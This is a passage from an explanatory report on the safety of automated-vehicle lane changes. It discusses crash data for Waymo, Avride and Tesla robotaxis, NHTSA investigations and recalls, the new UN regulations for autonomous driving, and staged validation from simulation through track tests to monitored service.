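| In a line of stopped cars that a fast car hit | 1 |
| Hit from another direction while stopped | 12 |
| Other | 18 |

In 60 of the 78 crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind or while it was stopped. Understanding AI concludes that Waymo probably could not have prevented most of the 78. That seems right for crashes in which the Waymo was waiting at a red light.

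The table doesn't show whether any of the 13 crashes into the back of a moving Waymo followed a lane change into a short gap. If an automated car moves into a short gap and the car behind hits it two seconds later, the crash is recorded as a rear-end collision, and the car behind may get the blame. A crash report should therefore give the time since the last lane change, the gap at that moment and the closing speed.

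Two crashes by Avride, a company that operates automated cars in Texas, show the difference between causing a crash and being struck. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces Avride's account of a collision in Dallas in December 2025. The car was moving from the left lane to the right at 7 mph and collided with a heavy truck that was going straight in the right lane. In an April 2026 report, also reproduced by Platform Aeronaut, an Avride car had moved into the middle lane to get around a parked work truck. A pickup then merged into the same lane from the other side and hit the Avride car.

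In the first case, the automated car entered an occupied lane. In the second, it had finished its lane change when the other driver moved into it. But Avride wrote both accounts, and video might show that the car could have anticipated the pickup. The second case resembles the self-play example of two cars that both need the middle lane.

The comparison with human drivers should cover each type of crash separately. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues did this for 11 types over 56.7 million miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*. For lane changes, the most relevant types are sideswipes between vehicles going the same way and rear-end collisions soon after the change. Splitting the data leaves fewer crashes of each type, so each comparison is less certain than the overall one.

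Raw crash counts are even harder to interpret. Federal rules require companies to report very minor contact, and Waymo estimates that 43% of its reported collisions changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Human drivers rarely report such bumps, and Waymo believes no reliable human benchmark for them is possible at present. The reporting rules also changed in June 2025 (Waymo, 2025), so a rise or fall in the counts around that date may be due to the new rules.

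Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had 14 reported crashes in about eight months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). The Next Web cites a calculation that this is about four times the rate for human drivers. The ratio depends heavily on whether the human figure includes minor contact. Tesla's cars also started out with human safety monitors on board, who may have prevented other crashes.

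### Recalls and investigations

The clearest US case about lane changes is NHTSA's investigation of Avride, opened in May 2026 after 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, one with an alleged minor injury (*ODI Resume*, 2026). Videos showed cars changing lanes into other vehicles or their paths, and failing to avoid vehicles and objects ahead. NHTSA suggested that the system might be too assertive and not competent enough to drive this way safely. NHTSA doesn't state in the notice how many of the 16 crashes involved a lane change.

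A trained operator was in the driver's seat in every crash. When Avride recalled the software in 223 vehicles in August, it acknowledged that the cars could move sideways with too little warning for the operator to intervene. On its fitted path, Car D in Tennessee reaches the lane marking after about two seconds, so an operator who needs 1.5 seconds to notice the problem and take the wheel has about half a second left. Human supervision is therefore a weaker safeguard for quick lane changes than for most other faults.

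NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) gives the cause only as "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence" in certain scenarios. As a remedy, Avride limited sideways movements, restricted which lanes the car could enter, and blocked lane changes when the software predicted a conflict. These changes work much like a safety filter, so they may prevent the crashes without improving the underlying decisions.

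Avride says it had fixed the fault on all its cars by 27 April, nine days before the investigation opened. It identified the fault as a safety defect only in August, after reviewing the crashes together with near misses and operator takeovers. A company that looks at each crash separately can miss a pattern that is obvious in the combined records.

Zoox found a fault in its driving software that had caused no crashes, so a monitoring programme that counted only collisions would have missed it. After one of its cars made a wide turn and stopped partly in the opposite lane in August 2025, the company searched its driving data and had found 62 unnecessary line crossings by early December. A software update in November fixed only some of the causes, so Zoox released a second update in December.

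Waymo's recalls concern the more basic question of whether the target lane is open at all. In July 2026 the company recalled software that could drive at speed into motorway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the car failing to recognise the zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The second cause is easy to miss in tests that present one hazard at a time, because a car that avoids debris by swerving into a closed lane would still pass a debris test.

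Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. California barred the cars from its freeways starting 11 November, citing repeated incursions despite earlier corrections. Waymo said that nobody was hurt on Highway 101 and that there was no collision.

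Waymo then stopped motorway driving throughout the country (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It had offered motorway driving in five of its 13 operating areas. Days later it issued two more recalls, covering closed motorway lanes and manual traffic control (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). They applied to all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The traffic control fault was that cars failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

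A separate case also raises doubts about software fixes. Waymo updated its cars in November 2025 so that they would stay stopped for school buses, but NHTSA found that most of the reported incidents happened after the update, and it opened a review of the remedy on 6 November 2026. The count doesn't prove that the fix had no effect, because the fleet may have grown and the period after the update may have been longer. Comparing incidents per encounter with a stopped school bus before and after the update would provide much better evidence.

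### What approval requires

Outside the United States, many countries approve vehicles under UN regulations. Regulation 157 covers systems that drive on motorways without constant supervision, and since its 2022 amendments they may also change lanes. Regulation 171 covers systems that a driver supervises. Both require physical tests but also accept simulation as evidence if the manufacturer shows that the simulator is valid for the purpose. The Council of the EU listed both among the regulations that a UN meeting might amend in June 2026, so anyone who claims compliance should name the version.

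At that meeting, the UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). There are two because countries belong to different treaties. Draft Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. Those countries have six months from the notification of 30 July to object (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will take effect at the end of January 2027. The other is a global technical regulation, which the United States and other members of the second treaty can incorporate into their own law.

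Neither draft sets a success rate that a system must reach. A session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* explains that the drafts rely more on safety management, a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough) and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, contrasts this approach with a single performance threshold. The approach leaves more to the assessor's judgement, but it also prevents a manufacturer from qualifying by doing well on one convenient measure.

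GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists simulation as one of three kinds of test in the global technical regulation, alongside track tests and driving on real roads. The tests must meet strict credibility criteria, as CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports, and the manufacturer must keep monitoring performance after release. A June 2026 proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would require manufacturers to document the scope of each set of simulation tools and identify its limitations. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* covers how to assess a simulator's credibility and confirm results with further tests.

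For lane changes, a validation document might state that the manufacturer compared the simulator with track tests on dry roads between 60 and 110 km/h, and that the smallest gap in simulation was within 2 m of the one measured on the track. The validation would then not cover results for rain or for 130 km/h. If the following vehicle on the track was a dummy on a moving platform, it would also not cover claims about how human drivers behind the car respond. A 99% success rate in simulation could support the safety case only within those limits.

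US federal practice relies less on approval before release. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and the regulator uses crash reports, investigations and recalls to find defects afterwards. A company therefore doesn't need a federal agency to accept its simulation results before starting a service. States can impose their own conditions, as California did when it barred Waymo from motorways.

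This may change. In its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), NHTSA asked for public views on the draft UN rules, including whether they conflict with US safety standards. Countries in the second treaty are expected to start incorporating all or part of a new regulation, or to explain in writing why they can't. Until the United States incorporates one, a public report on a US system may not describe how the simulator was validated, so readers should ask.

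### From simulation to monitored service

A policy can move from simulation to public roads in stages, each adding something the previous one lacked. Paoletto reports that Waymo expands through closed-course trials and then phased testing on public roads. Testers should write down the conditions for stopping before each stage begins, because they may be tempted to explain away a bad result once a launch date is close.

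| Stage | What it adds | What should halt it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Many trials and survivable crashes | An avoidable crash with a plausible cause, or a result that depends on an unverified setting |
| Test track | Real sensors, tyres, brakes and delay | Gaps or braking outside the range that the simulator predicted |
| Supervised driving | Real traffic and human followers | A takeover that prevented a likely crash, or hard braking by a follower |
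| Monitored service | Rare events and long exposure | A serious crash that the car caused, or a fault that returns after a fix |

The track stage tests the simulator as much as the policy. Suppose the simulator predicts that the smallest gap in a certain lane change will be between 18 and 22 m, but the average over ten track runs is 15 m. Even if 15 m is acceptable, the tester should stop testing, find the cause and rerun the simulations, because the same error could affect thousands of simulated cases that nobody will repeat on a track.

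With instrumented cars like those in Tennessee, a tester can isolate the effect of the sensors. The tester gives the policy the positions that the ego vehicle's sensors measured, then the accurate satellite positions of the same vehicles, and counts how often its decision changes. If the policy requests a lane change with the measured positions but not with the accurate ones, the sensors caused the mistake.

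Before the policy controls a car in traffic, it can run in the background while a human drives. The software records each lane change it would have made, and the tester checks the gap at that moment. This is an easy way to find requests to enter an occupied lane. It can't show what would have happened next because, as in a replay, the other drivers were responding to the human driver's decision.

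When the policy is driving, a low crash count may be due mostly to the operator. The tester should record every takeover and rerun the last few seconds in simulation without it, using several plausible reaction times for the following driver. The Avride crashes suggest starting with slow lane changes and long gaps, so that the operator has time to act. After 300 lane changes without a takeover or hard braking by a following driver, either event could still occur in up to 1% of lane changes, which is far too often for a service without operators.

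The size of the fleet determines how soon rare faults appear. Suppose a fault occurs once in 100,000 lane changes and each car makes 200 a day. Ten cars would have the fault about once in 50 days, while 1,000 cars would have it about twice a day. Expanding the fleet in steps gives the company a chance to find the fault while it still occurs rarely, if the company waits long enough at each step and looks for near misses as well as crashes.

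When a fault appears in service, the company should suspend the manoeuvre involved, but not necessarily the whole fleet. Waymo could suspend motorway driving and continue on city streets. Similarly, a company with a lane-change fault could limit its cars to mandatory lane changes with long gaps, and choose routes that need few of these changes.

The engineers should then reproduce the fault in simulation before they fix it. If the old software doesn't fail in the simulator, a successful run with the new software is no evidence that the fix works. Once they can reproduce the fault, they should test the fix on new variations of the case, rerun the earlier lane-change tests in case the fix has broken something else, and repeat the track and supervised stages with the new version.
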